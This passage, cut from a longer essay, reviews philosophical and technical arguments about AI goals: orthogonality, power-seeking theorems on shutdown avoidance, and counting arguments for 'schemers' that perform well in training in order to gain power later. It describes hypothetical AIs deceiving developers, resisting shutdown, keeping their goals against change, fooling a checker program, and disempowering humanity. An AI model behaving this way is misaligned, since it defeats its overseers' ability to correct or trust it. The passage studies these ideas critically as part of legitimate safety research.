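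Muehlhauser replied that he didn't understand why an intelligent system would decide that its final goal was stupid and change it, since it would then be less likely to achieve that goal. A reader added that pi is a poor example of a goal too simple to occupy a great mind. People with no built-in desire to study pi have spent years proving theorems about it, inventing faster algorithms and building special computers to calculate it.

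These replies weaken the example more than the thesis behind it. Goertzel's claim about which minds are likely is compatible with Bostrom's claim about which minds can be described. But the correlation Goertzel expects between intelligence and goals could be a dangerous one. His thesis would also be true if the methods that produce very capable AIs tended to produce ruthless ones.

A commenter on Armstrong's draft gave a more specific reason to expect a link between intelligence and goals. He wrote that orthogonality "dissolves" once we say what kind of intelligence we mean. He argued that if an AI becomes as intelligent as an adult by absorbing human culture, its training will have given it human goals and a human sense of which goals are stupid. The AI would then be unlikely to cover the universe with smiley faces, because people think that is stupid.

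Specifying a training process does narrow the likely goals. The commenter's opponent said that anyone who thinks superintelligence reveals something about goals should have to give a specific argument, and a theory of cultural learning is such an argument. However, it is possible to learn what people value without coming to value it. A con man, for example, has to understand honesty very well. Human cultures have also produced everyone on Armstrong's list, including the serial killers, even though those people had human brains as well as a human upbringing.

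The commenter's second example was a mind so large that its parts have to work together despite signal delays. He suggested that some moral systems would lead the parts to fight one another, and that the rules that prevented this might resemble our own morality. Such a mind probably would need internal cooperation, but that cooperation might not extend to outsiders. Another participant pointed out in a related argument that many groups of hunter-gatherers were loyal to their own members and almost constantly at war with their neighbours.

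### How hard it is to define a paperclip

Bostrom thinks that an AI with a simple goal would be easier to create than one with human-like values. Will Newsome, who had worked at the Singularity Institute for a year, suspected that a paperclip maximiser would be harder to create than an AI with human-like values. A paperclip maximiser needs a definition of a paperclip. Shape, size, density and the ability to hold sheets of paper together may all matter, and an AI has no ready-made language for them. Newsome argued that an AI might find human values more easily, by examining the process that created it. He also thought that builders would struggle to keep any goal stable while an AI rewrote its own software.

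The first reply to Newsome was that "paperclip" is only a label in these arguments, and that an AI that filled the universe with any simple object would be just as bad. Newsome agreed that such an AI would be easier to build than a friendly one, so his claim was about paperclips and other highly arbitrary objects.

Other participants tried to define paperclips anyway. One defined a paperclip as 10 centimetres of steel wire, 1 millimetre thick, with three half-circle bends at stated distances from the end. Another suggested collecting a million paperclips, finding the 10,000 most alike, and counting as a paperclip anything within their range of variation.

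Someone then applied the second method to people and found that a definition based on the 10,000 most similar people would leave out many others. If an AI's definition of "person" missed 1% of eight billion people, it would leave 80 million unprotected, whereas missing 1% of paperclips would harm nobody. The best reason to think that paperclips are the easier goal is that a rough definition of them is good enough, even if an exact one may be hard to write.

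Newsome pointed out that if an AI understands human concepts well enough for its builders to skip defining "paperclip", it could also understand a written account of what people want. Today's language models can interpret both, so the two goals now differ less in how hard they are to state. Builders still have to make an AI pursue the goal it understands, and they can tolerate far more error when that goal is to make paperclips.

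### The charge of incoherence

Some critics think the dangerous AIs in these arguments could not work at all. In *The Maverick Nanny with a Dopamine Drip*, Loosemore (2014) considers an AI whose programmers tell it to maximise human happiness. The AI concludes that it should put everyone on a drip of dopamine, a chemical that the brain uses to signal reward, and ignores the programmers' protests. Loosemore argues that such a machine must treat its own conclusions as beyond question, an assumption he calls the "Doctrine of Logical Infallibility". But he thinks a superintelligence would also know that its reasoning can go wrong, notice the contradiction, and redesign itself to be safe.

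The argument works against one kind of machine, an AI whose goal really is to do what its programmers meant. Their horrified reaction is strong evidence that it has misunderstood them, and a system that knows it is fallible should take that evidence seriously. Loosemore makes a similar point about a scenario of Yudkowsky's, in which an AI told to check its plans with its programmers rewires their brains so that they approve. Loosemore asks why it didn't consult them before the surgery. The answer depends on the code. A rule that forbids action without permission would stop the AI, whereas a goal of getting as many approvals as possible might not.

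An AI with a bad goal doesn't have to be mistaken about anything. Suppose a call centre pays an employee for each call he finishes. He knows that his manager wants satisfied customers, but he hangs up on people anyway because he wants the money. He can admit that his reasoning is fallible, and wanting to finish more calls doesn't contradict his belief about what his manager wants. An AI could likewise know that its programmers wanted happiness while it wanted dopamine. If it discovered that it was overconfident, it would have a reason to correct that, but not to adopt the programmers' goal.

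Loosemore also compares two kinds of design by how likely they are to succeed. The first is a logical system with explicit goals. The second is a "swarm relaxation" system, in which many small parts adjust to one another under many weak constraints, as he believes happens in human brains. In 2014 he counted no working general intelligences of the first kind and seven billion of the second, all of them human. He expects a system of the second kind to take more context into account and to depend less on any single statement of its goal. This is a reason to doubt that future AIs will have one rigid goal, though it doesn't make such an AI impossible. Swarm relaxation systems wouldn't necessarily be safe either, since some of the humans he counted were tyrants.

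### Minds that reconsider their goals

Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, find a different problem in the argument that AI could cause human extinction. The argument often rests on two premises: that a superintelligent AI would be beyond our control, and that any level of intelligence can go with any goal. They think the first is true only of general intelligence, the kind humans have but at a higher level, and the second only of instrumental intelligence, the ability to find means to a given end. Humans can reflect on their goals and revise them for ethical reasons, so a mind that surpassed us in nearly every way should be able to do so too. If the two premises use "intelligence" in different senses, the conclusion doesn't follow.

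Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal, but argues that it would judge the goal by that same goal. For example, a paperclip maximiser wondering whether to preserve ecosystems instead would still want paperclips, so it would ask which goal would lead to more of them. The answer is nearly always its present goal, so it would keep that goal.

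Häggström imagines one exception, in which a more powerful AI captures the paperclip maximiser and threatens to destroy every paperclip it finds unless the maximiser adopts the goal of preserving ecosystems. If the maximiser agrees, the other AI will maintain a mountain-sized heap of 10^17 paperclips. The maximiser accepts because this leads to more paperclips, and its goal then really does become preserving ecosystems.

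The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why a machine clever enough to be superintelligent, but with the goal of making paperclips, could not see that some goals are better. Häggström first answered that a machine which switched goals for that reason could never have had paperclips as its final goal. He later admitted that this answer is partly circular, because it assumes that stable final goals are possible. That assumption would be wrong if three things were true: there are objective moral truths, any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and any agent that knows them must act on them. Häggström calls this combination the "Moral Realism Tall Order" and is sceptical of it. Even if it is true, people might not be safe. If the true morality required as much pleasure as possible, a superintelligence might replace us with something that produces pleasure more efficiently.

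A commenter on Armstrong's draft described one way intelligence and goals could be linked. AIs might need some general philosophical ability to improve themselves beyond a certain point, and that ability might lead them all to the same view about which goal is right. Armstrong asked why philosophical ability should have this effect when nobody expects it of mathematical ability. The commenter answered that, among the minds we know, those that can use philosophical reasoning to improve how they make decisions also tend to use it to choose their goals. That is true of humans, but humans are a single example, and they disagree a great deal about goals.

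Häggström's argument is most convincing for a mind that already has one clear final goal. He doubts that humans have such a goal, and thinks we are willing to try out new aims because our goals are confused. An AI with a similar mix of half-formed aims would have no fixed standard for rejecting a change, so its goals might drift as it learned, and this could move them closer to human values or further away.

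Häggström, crediting Armstrong, describes a possibility between stable goals and a single true morality. An AI's goals might change as it develops and settle at one of several stable points. In that case, builders could not give it whatever goal they liked, but they could try to start it near a good stable point.

Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, defends another intermediate view in *The Obliqueness Thesis* (2024). She rejects both orthogonality and the idea that all minds converge on the same goals as they become more intelligent. In her view, minds don't divide neatly into beliefs, which improve with intelligence, and values, which stay the same, partly because learning can change the concepts in which a mind expresses its values. For example, a hypothetical AI that wants to preserve every species might learn that biologists define "species" in several conflicting ways. Its original goal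 doesn't settle which definition to use, so it has to work out a more precise one. A less intelligent AI might never have noticed the problem. This leaves open which goal the AI will choose, and many different goals may remain possible for highly intelligent minds.

### Values that come from evolution or from text

Heylighen's *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (August 2026) argues that real intelligence can't be separated from values because thinking requires them. In animals the two evolved together. A bitter taste makes an animal spit out a berry before the poison can kill it, so the taste is both a prediction and a value judgement. Such reactions also direct the animal's attention.

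Without such a guide, a mind would have far too many possibilities to consider. Heylighen estimates that a 500-word answer from a vocabulary of 10,000 words could take 10^2,000 forms. He concludes that an AI that judged everything by a single goal would never finish its calculations. Language models avoid the problem by learning from human writing which continuations are plausible, and he thinks they absorb human values in the process. He puts the probability that such a model would propose human flesh as a raw material, if asked to design a paperclip factory, at zero.

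No mind can check every possibility, but a mind can pursue a single goal without doing so. Chess programs have one final goal, to win, and they choose moves superbly using limited searches and rough estimates. They favour positions with active pieces only because such positions tend to lead to wins. Heylighen could fairly reply that the real world is much less orderly than chess and that such shortcuts often fail outside the game they were made for. That makes a general paperclip maximiser harder to build, but it doesn't show that one is impossible.

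Heylighen's claim about language models concerns minds produced by training, so it bears directly on the AIs that people make. These models learn from human text, which is a good reason to expect some human-like habits. But a probability of zero is too low, because models choose their words partly at random and human writing includes plenty of cruelty. Developers also train models further with rewards, and Heylighen himself describes how systems exploit loopholes in a reward to score well without doing what their designers wanted.

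### Can build, can build as easily, will build

Suppose a laboratory could spend $1 billion to build a mind that counts sand, or $10 billion to build one that looks after people. If customers will pay only for the second, the laboratory will probably build that one despite the higher cost. If it can't tell the two apart until after the sale, it may build the cheaper one by mistake.

People often confuse these claims. *A tale of 2.5 orthogonality theses*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, attributes this partly to the word "orthogonal", which many people take to mean "uncorrelated". In the essay's small poll, 14 of 16 people answered that the thesis implies little or no relationship between intelligence and goals. In a differently worded version, 10 of 13 chose answers about what is theoretically possible. The essay also criticises Armstrong's phrase "extremely little constraint",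 because readers could easily take it to mean that a very intelligent AI is about equally likely to have any goal.

In *Orthogonality Thesis*, Yudkowsky's strong form of the thesis is that an intelligent agent can pursue any goal with no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. This claims more than that such agents are possible, but it doesn't predict which ones will be built. If aliens paid us a million dollars for every paperclip, we would have no special trouble working out how to make a lot of them. This is good evidence that planning for paperclips requires no unusual kind of thought. But the people in the example want the money, so it doesn't show whether a training method would produce a final desire for paperclips as readily as some other desire.

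The table shows which of the three claims each argument addresses, whether or not it succeeds.

| Argument | Can people build it? | Can they build it as easily? | Will they build it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bostrom's orthogonality thesis | No, only whether it is logically possible | No | No |
| Armstrong's case for AIs that people could build | Yes, but without proof | No | No |
| Yudkowsky's strong form | Partly | Only the planning, not the training | No |
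| Newsome on paperclips, and the replies | No | Yes | No |
| Loosemore on incoherence | Yes | No | Yes, through his view of which designs succeed |
| Müller and Cannon, and Häggström's answer | Yes, for goals that last | No | Partly |
| Taylor on beliefs and values | Yes, for goals that last | Partly | No |
| Goertzel, and the commenter on cultural learning | No | Partly | Yes |
| Heylighen on evolved and learned values | Yes | Yes | Yes, for language models |

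Most arguments about what people will build rely on facts about builders and their methods. The forum essay gives a hopeful example. Nearly all developers want an AI that is compatible with human life, so if such an AI is about as easy to build as any other, most advanced AIs will probably be of that kind. If it is much harder, developers may fail to build one despite wanting to. The orthogonality thesis doesn't settle which of these is true.

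## Whether most minds would seek power

Instrumental convergence is the claim that agents with very different final goals would pursue some of the same means, such as resources and self-preservation. For example, a person who wants to count sand and a person who wants to cure malaria could both use money, and both need to stay alive. If the claim is true, we could predict part of an AI's behaviour without knowing its final goal.

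In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), the philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow attributes the claim to Bostrom and the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro. Omohundro argued in 2008 that we should expect an advanced AI to want to survive, keep its desires, improve itself and acquire resources, whatever else it wanted. Bostrom's list also includes better technology. He writes that such things would make success more likely for "a wide range of final goals and a wide range of situations", and infers that a "broad spectrum" of intelligent agents would probably pursue them. Later writers often sum up the list as "power".

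Bostrom doesn't specify how much of this class of minds his claim covers. Goertzel asked what share of the minds that are physically likely to arise would count as a "broad spectrum". Gallow proves that whenever two actions have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible sets of desires favour each action. Seeking power is therefore the better choice for infinitely many goals and the worse choice for infinitely many others. To compare these two groups, we need a way to count or weight goals.

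### Three end states against one

*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) proposes a way to count the agents that would seek power. In its model, an agent moves between a finite number of states and receives a reward in each. A reward function lists the reward for every state, and a policy specifies what the agent does in every state. An optimal policy collects the most reward over time, with later rewards counting for less if the agent is impatient. The paper examines what optimal policies have in common when the environment stays the same and the reward function varies.

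Suppose an agent has two possible moves. One shuts it down for good. The other keeps it on and lets it then choose one of three end states, where it must stay. The agent is perfectly patient, so only the reward in its end state matters. If the rewards for shutdown and the three other end states are drawn independently from the same continuous distribution, each has a one in four chance of being the highest. Shutdown is therefore best with probability 1/4, and staying on is best with probability 3/4.

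By the same calculation, the agent has a 3/4 chance of avoiding any given one of A, B and C. Shutdown differs from them only because the agent must accept or reject it at the first move. The result also depends on the agent's patience, because an agent that cared only about its next reward would compare shutdown with the junction, and each would be better half the time.

Suppose designers make shutdown the best state in 90% of cases and leave the other 10% to chance. Staying on is then best in three-quarters of that 10%, or 7.5% of all cases. Even with a million other end states instead of three, the figure would stay just under 10%. But if customers pay for work that a machine can do only while it is on, designers might instead make A the best state in 90% of cases, and staying on would then be best in 97.5% of cases.

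### What "most reward functions" means

None of this contradicts the theorems, because Turner and colleagues count reward functions without estimating which ones people will use. They start with any reward function and shuffle its rewards among the states in every possible way. For example, there are 24 ways to assign rewards of 10, 6, 3 and 1 to the four end states. Six give the 10 to shutdown, and 18 give it to A, B or C. They say a statement such as "staying on is better than shutdown" holds for most reward functions if, whichever function they start with, the statement is true for at least as many of the shuffled versions as the reverse is.

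The proof relies on symmetry. If shutdown is best in one version, swapping its reward with A's gives a version in which A is best. Swapping with B or C works too, and no two of these swaps produce the same version. Every version that favours shutdown therefore has three counterparts that favour staying on. In larger environments, the argument works whenever the options after one move include a relabelled copy of the options after another. The original theorems guaranteed only that at least half the versions would favour the larger set of options. Turner and Tadepalli (2022), in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*, raised this to at least three-quarters when one end state is compared with three.

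The theorems also cover probability distributions over reward functions, including the one that favours shutdown 90% of the time. That distribution has four shuffled versions, one for each end state the designers could favour. Staying on is best 7.5% of the time if they favour shutdown and 97.5% of the time if they favour A, B or C, which averages to 75% across the four versions. Three of the four versions favour staying on, as the theorem requires, but the designers are using the one that favours shutdown.

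Turner and colleagues recognise that some versions may be more likely than others, and that designers usually try to specify a good reward function. They add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

Their definition of power is also narrower than the everyday meaning. The power of a state s is:

power(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) ÷ γ) × average of [V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here γ is a number between 0 and 1 that is higher for more patient agents, R(s) is the reward for s, and V* is the most reward an agent starting in s can collect, with later rewards discounted. The average is over reward functions, and the factor in front converts the total to a reward per step. If rewards are drawn uniformly between 0 and 1, the shutdown state has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw, and the junction has a power of 3/4, the average of the highest of three draws.

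An optimal agent doesn't always seek power in this sense. A central station may have trains to three towns, while a local bus goes directly to two of them. The station offers more options, but it is a detour for anyone going to either of those two towns. Turner and colleagues give an example with this structure, in which moving to the less powerful state is optimal with probability 2/3. They conjecture that very patient agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others, but acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand when an agent that seeks power would take it from others.

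### From optimal agents to trained ones

Real AIs rarely follow optimal policies, so Turner and Tadepalli replace optimality with a weaker condition, retargetability. It applies to any decision procedure with adjustable settings, such as the rewards engineers use in training. The procedure is retargetable from one set of outcomes to another if shuffling the settings can always redirect it from the first set to the second.

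In their example from the video game Pac-Man, the player can run into a ghost and die, or survive and reach a cherry or an apple. If the player values death at 10, the cherry at 5 and the apple at 0, death is best, but swapping death's value with that of either fruit makes survival best. Of the six ways to assign the three values, two favour death and four favour survival. Even a procedure that picks an outcome at random will survive two times out of three, whatever its settings. But the theorem doesn't apply to a procedure that always runs into the ghost, because that procedure isn't retargetable.

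Turner and Tadepalli also discuss Montezuma's Revenge, a game whose first room contains a key, while the swords, torches and amulets are elsewhere. Suppose an optimal agent is rewarded for the items it holds at the end. At least three times as many ways of shuffling the rewards among the items would make it leave the room as would make it stay. DQN, an early learning algorithm, never reaches the key, so no choice of item rewards would make it leave. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that better training methods will be more retargetable, and that sufficiently advanced ones will tend to produce agents that seek power.

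Designers can more easily direct a method that is easy to retarget. Even if most of its settings lead to power-seeking, they can use one that doesn't, provided they can find it. Turner and Tadepalli say their results don't prove that people will build AIs that seek power over the world. They also warn that rewards change a network during training without necessarily becoming its goal.

*Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramar, 2023) considers only goals that fit an agent's training, meaning reward functions for which its behaviour in training was optimal. During training in the game CoinRun, the coin was always at the end of the level, so "reach the coin" and "reach the end" both fit. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and ran to the end.

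Krakovna and Kramar then imagine a trained agent in an unfamiliar situation, where it can shut down or carry on. The shutdown state gives its reward only once, but the agent can return to some other states repeatedly. Suppose that shutdown gives a reward of 10, while another state gives 4 per visit and the agent's future visits to it are together worth two immediate ones. The agent then prefers shutdown, by 10 to 8. If we swap the two rewards, it prefers to carry on, by 20 to 4. Neither state appeared in training, so the new goal fits the training as well as the old one. If n states allow such a swap, the agent avoids shutdown under at least n/(n + 1) of the goals that fit. With three such states, the share is again at least 3/4.

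This brings the argument closer to the trained-in class, but Krakovna and Kramar list several assumptions it requires. The agent must learn a goal and be patient enough, there must be finitely many states and actions, and no reward can be negative. No state from training can be reachable from the new situation. Finally, every goal that fits the training must be equally likely to be the one the agent learns.

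The last assumption is a random-draw inference within a smaller class. It ignores any inductive bias, the tendency of a learning method to reach some solutions rather than others that fit the training data equally well. It also treats rewards in new situations as unconnected to rewards in familiar ones. The CoinRun agent did in new levels what it had done in old ones, as if the rewards were connected. A habit carried over from training could make an agent more or less likely to resist shutdown, so we can't tell from the count alone whether this would raise or lower the 3/4.

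### Choosing with random desires

Gallow accepts the random draw for the sake of argument. He imagines a superintelligent agent called Sia, whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. He assumes that, before we know her desires, we expect her to like every outcome to the same degree, that she is as likely to like an outcome more than this as less, and that how much she likes one outcome is independent of how much she likes the others. In any single decision between two actions, Sia is then equally likely to prefer either one, even if one would bring her vast resources.

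Gallow finds three biases when Sia has more options or makes several decisions in a row. She is somewhat more likely to choose actions that leave less to chance, to keep her present desires, and to make choices that give her more options later. The last bias resembles the result of Turner and colleagues. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival, resources, technology or cognitive improvement.

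A simple example explains the bias towards keeping desires. Suppose that Sia can either keep her desires and then choose between a and b, or change them and then certainly choose a. Changing them leads to one outcome, while keeping them lets her choose the better of two others. If the values of all three outcomes are independent draws from the same distribution, she will keep her desires with probability 2/3.

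In *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence*, Southan, Ward and Semler (2025) argue that instrumental rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that has dropped a goal no longer has it and so isn't neglecting any goal of its own. Gallow's weaker claim may survive this objection. Sia still has her old desires when she decides whether to keep them, and Gallow claims only that she is more likely to keep them, not that dropping them would be irrational.

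Wanting more choices is also different from wanting to survive. In one of Gallow's examples, Sia can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and, if she lives, face the same decision again. If the game has at most ten rounds, she has eleven possible plans, because she can take the safe option in any of the ten rounds or never take it. Ten of these plans start with Russian roulette, so if she is equally likely to adopt any plan, there is a 91% chance that she risks her life in the first round.

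Gallow concludes that these biases at best weakly support the view that superintelligence would lead to catastrophe. People might threaten Sia's future options, but they might also give her more decisions to make. Even if random desires made her more likely to exterminate humanity than to take up dancing, she might still be very unlikely to do either.

### From wanting power to taking over

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, separates three claims that people often treat as one:

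1. Power would help agents achieve a wide range of goals.
2. A wide range of agents would probably pursue power.
3. A wide range of agents would probably pursue so much power that, if they succeeded, they would permanently disempower humanity.

Predictions of catastrophe need the third claim, but many arguments support only the first. Sharadin argues in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence* that even the first claim requires an account of what it means to promote a goal, and that existing accounts don't support the dangerous conclusion.

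The second claim doesn't follow from the first because an agent may value what it would have to give up for power more than the power itself. Gallow would find a billion dollars useful, but he won't try to become a billionaire because he values the time it would take more than the money. The third claim is stronger than the second. Thorstad wouldn't rob a bank tomorrow even if he could get away with it, because he cares about other people, fairness and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that a country may seek power without destroying all its competitors, since it may care at least a little about the people who live in them.

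An AI that cares a little about people may still disempower them. Suppose it gives human freedom a value of 1,000 and each paperclip a value of 0.001. It would give up human freedom for anything over a million paperclips. If the total value of paperclips could never exceed 500, it wouldn't do so for any number of them. Thorstad expects AIs to be misaligned to some degree, and notes that even slightly overvaluing green tea would count as misalignment. But he sees no good argument that they will be misaligned in a way that would make them willing to disempower humans to achieve their goals.

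Thorstad argues that the theorems of Turner and colleagues don't provide one. They concern shutdown, and an agent could avoid shutdown without taking over the world. They also depend on how we count states. He imagines replacing the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of harmless states that the agent can move around in but never leave. If Dreamland has 30 states, A, B and C are the only alternatives, and rewards are assigned independently at random, there is a 91% chance that the best state is in Dreamland.

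Thorstad thinks defenders of the theorems then have two options. They can accept that most agents would enter Dreamland, but then engineers could avoid the danger by building a Dreamland. Or they can reply that a sophisticated agent would regard all 30 states as much the same, but then we can't predict what it would do by counting states. The second option is more plausible, because real goals probably distinguish between more outcomes in the outside world than between ways of counting sheep. But this is a claim about which goals agents are likely to have, and it needs evidence about how agents get their goals.

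Thorstad makes a similar point about his own values. He would much rather help an old lady across the street than rob, blackmail or murder her. If we shuffled the values he gives to these four outcomes, 18 of the 24 versions would rank a crime first, the same proportion as in the shutdown example. Yet he doesn't think he could easily have become a criminal, and adding more crimes to the list wouldn't make that any likelier. He expects a superintelligence with imperfect training to learn in a similar way that disempowering humanity is wrong. The comparison is a good reason not to treat every shuffled version as equally likely. It gives much weaker support to his optimism about training, because an AI might understand morality without caring about it.

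In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) replies to Gallow and an earlier paper by Thorstad, arguing that there is some truth in the idea of convergence. He considers agents that maximise the expected value of a final outcome, and assumes that we have no reason to expect their goals to favour any outcome over another. Under these assumptions, he shows that power is a convergent instrumental goal on several definitions. But he proves that we cannot rank all of an agent's options by power, or by any other convergent goal, unless we know something about its final goals.

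How an agent ranks its options can depend on its goals. Suppose one option gives an agent a choice of two outcomes. The other is a coin toss that gives it a choice of four outcomes if it wins and a single fixed outcome if it loses. If the values of outcomes are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the choice of two is worth 0.67 on average and the coin toss 0.65. Now suppose the agent is hard to please, so each outcome has a 1% chance of being worth 1 and is otherwise worth nothing. The coin toss is then worth more, about 0.025 compared with 0.020.

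Such problems matter less when an agent has a good chance of absolute power. Whatever its goals, an agent that could bring about any outcome would do at least as well by its own standards as it could with fewer options. Tarsney therefore thinks convergence is more useful for predicting what agents will do when they have a good chance of absolute or nearly absolute power, and these are also the agents people fear most. But an agent that could get what it wanted without such power would gain nothing by seeking it, and any risk or other downside would be a reason not to try.

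Tarsney treats power-seeking as a default tendency that designers might be able to remove. He says an argument from this tendency to catastrophe needs two more premises: that before releasing an agent, designers would find it hard to be very confident they had removed the tendency, and that a superhuman agent that wanted power would pose catastrophic risks. He isn't sure how hard the tendency will be to remove. In the four-state example, this means he isn't sure whether designers can make shutdown best 90% of the time. Even if they can, a 7.5% chance of resistance would be alarming in a machine that could overpower us.

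## Counting the networks that training could produce

Krakovna and Kramar assumed that an agent is equally likely to learn any goal that fits its training. Much of the current dispute about AI goals is over whether that assumption is justified. The dispute concerns the neural networks that perform well on a given set of training data, a far smaller class than all possible minds. Even this class may contain many more dangerous networks than safe ones, and people disagree about how much that matters.

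### What training leaves open

A neural network is, in effect, a long formula containing adjustable numbers called parameters. A large language model can have around a trillion of them, and together they determine its output for each input. Engineers use a number called the loss to measure how badly the outputs match the training data. Training usually starts with random parameters and repeatedly changes all of them slightly to lower the loss on a few examples at a time. The standard method for doing this is stochastic gradient descent (SGD).

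Two networks can have the same low loss on their training data and still behave differently on new inputs. Suppose engineers train a network on 1,000 labelled photographs of cats and dogs. It might generalise, which means it learns what distinguishes cats from dogs and labels new photographs correctly, or it might overfit, which means it memorises the 1,000 answers and labels new photographs more or less at random. Which one happens depends on the inductive bias of the network's design and of SGD.

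### Carlsmith's strict and hazy arguments

A network might also learn to behave well for a bad reason. In *Scheming AIs*, Carlsmith (2023) considers "schemers", AIs that understand how their developers train them and perform well in order to gain power later, for themselves or for other AIs. For example, an AI that wanted to fill the world with staples might help its users for years because its developers would retrain it if it didn't.

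He sets out a "strict counting argument" for expecting schemers:

1. An AI that does well in training without scheming needs a fairly specific goal. If developers reward it for collecting gold coins, it must want gold coins, something that nearly always goes with them, or the reward itself.
2. A schemer can have almost any long-term goal, such as paperclips, staples or happiness, provided that doing well in training helps to achieve it.
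3. There are therefore more schemers than non-schemers among the AIs that do well.
4. Other things being equal, we should expect SGD to produce a schemer.

Carlsmith doesn't rely on this version, because SGD might favour one whole kind of AI over the other. He compares the problem to guessing where Bob went for dinner. A ratio of ten Chinese restaurants to every Mexican one in Bob's town has some bearing on the answer, but Bob may prefer Mexican food.

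He also shows how quickly selection can offset a large difference in numbers. Suppose there are 2^100 scheming goals for every non-scheming goal, and each step of training can halve the range of goals that remain. A hundred steps would then be enough to offset that ratio, and training a very large model may take more than a million. The figure of 2^100 is invented, and the steps help only if they select against scheming in particular. Steps that only make an AI better at its work would not change the ratio.

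Carlsmith gives more weight to a "hazy counting argument", which says that there seem to be lots of ways for an AI to become a schemer and still do well in training, so we should take the possibility seriously unless we have a strong reason to think training won't produce one. He admits that the argument is unprincipled. He puts the probability of scheming at about 25% for an AI that was trained by standard methods on long, varied tasks, pursues goals coherently, understands its situation and is somewhat more capable than a human.

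That estimate also rests on arguments about the path SGD takes. An AI might pick up an ambitious long-term goal early in training because the goal happened to help with its tasks, then start scheming once it understood its situation. Or making an AI into a schemer might be the smallest change that raises its score. Scheming goals could be so common that one is nearly always close by, although SGD would have to reach it through many small changes that each improved performance.

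### The same count applied to overfitting

In 2024 Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope attacked both versions in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, an essay for the AI Optimists blog. They built a parallel argument about whether trained networks overfit, a question we can already answer. In this argument, a network must compute a fairly specific function to generalise, whereas a network that overfits can do almost anything with new inputs. More functions therefore overfit than generalise, so other things being equal, SGD should produce a network that overfits.

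Their example is a network that learns to add two numbers of up to four digits. There are 100 million such problems and 19,999 possible answers, so about 10^430,100,828 functions assign an answer to every problem. The researchers who ran the experiment trained the network on 992 problems. About 10^430,096,561 of the functions answer all 992 correctly. A random function from this set would get only about 5,000 of the other 100 million problems right, yet real networks do generalise on this task.

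Networks can represent bad functions, which fit the training data but fail on new data. In one experiment with a two-way choice, SGD produced a network that was right 98.5% of the time on new data. Nearby in parameter space, the researchers found networks that fitted the training data almost perfectly but scored below 53% on new data, where guessing would score 50%. Wider networks can represent even more bad functions, yet they usually generalise better than narrow ones.

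SGD is clearly nothing like a uniform draw from the functions that fit the training data. Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference for the mistake of treating it as one, and they think the same mistake undermines counts of goals. They also apply the criticism to the hazy version of the counting argument, since there seem to be many ways for a network to overfit too.

A defender could answer that goals are more basic than behaviour, so we may spread probability evenly over goals even though we may not over functions. Belrose and Pope reject this because they regard talk of goals as a way of summarising behaviour. They imagine a hospital where a language model proposes plans for an operation and a second program picks the plan least likely to lead to a lawsuit. If the system has an enormous number of plans to choose from, they expect it to pick one that fools the second program,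 such as telling staff to clean the operating theatre forever. They don't expect it to blackmail the hospital into cancelling all surgery, although that would also prevent lawsuits.

This is plausible for such a crude system. But a woman who books a flight because she wants to be in New York has a goal in a stronger sense. She has an idea of where she wants to be and uses it to choose what to do. An AI that plans as well as she does might have goals of the same kind.

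Belrose and Pope conclude that the probability of scheming arising by itself is perhaps 0.1% or less. Refuting an argument for scheming can't establish a figure that low, because it only returns us to what we had reason to believe before. They do offer some positive evidence, which is that networks tend to learn functions whose outputs change little when the inputs change slightly, while a schemer would have to change its behaviour drastically on noticing subtle signs that it could escape. This is a reason to expect less scheming, though networks can learn sharp distinctions when their training requires them.

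### How far the comparison goes

One reader objected that networks didn't generalise well until engineers found methods to make them do so. Someone who expected overfitting in the early days would often have been right, and we may now be at a similarly early stage with scheming. This is a fair reason not to treat a solved problem as typical of unsolved ones. But the argument from counting functions still fails, because it gives the same absurd odds against generalisation whatever method the engineers use.

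Carlsmith had used Bob's dinner to explain why he distrusted the strict argument, and he extended the story in his reply to the essay. Bob's town now has 1,000 Chinese restaurants, 100 Mexican ones and one Indian one. On another day Bob played golf, even though the town has 1,000 cinemas and only 100 golf courses. Counting would have misled us about his day out, but this is very little evidence about where he had dinner. In the same way, the failure of one count doesn't show that SGD disfavours schemers. To show that, we need a property that SGD favours and that networks which generalise have but schemers lack. Simplicity is the obvious candidate, but schemers may be simple too.

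Overfitting is also much easier to detect than scheming. Developers test the network on data held back from training and discard the network if it fails. A schemer that recognised the test would pass. All the evidence that networks generalise comes from behaviour that somebody checked, and a competent schemer would behave well in those checks.

Some people who reject the 0.1% figure still accept that the strict argument is very weak, because it depends on a uniform distribution over goals. One of them considered the hazy version weak evidence rather than no evidence, and thought scheming could more plausibly arise if developers accidentally chose data and rewards that favour deceptive AIs over honest ones.

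The short essay *counting arguments in ai safety* (May 2026) takes a position between the two camps. In the discussion below it, a reader argued that if the parameters of a gigantic network were set at random, only a vanishingly small fraction of the superintelligent results would be friendly. The author replied that hardly any of the possible organisms as clever as a mouse have legs, since most would be blobs of brain, yet it isn't hard to set up a selection process that reliably produces legs. The author thinks that counts give some evidence, but less when they have less to do with how people train AIs, and that we don't know how hard it is to select for AIs that won't kill us.

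### A burglar alarm with 27 settings

The argument about addition and the gigantic network involve counts of different things. SGD adjusts parameters rather than picking a function from a list, and many parameter settings can produce the same function. *Deep learning generalizes because the parameter-function map is biased towards simple functions* (2018) calls this relation between settings and functions the parameter-function map, and argues that for many kinds of network it favours simple functions.

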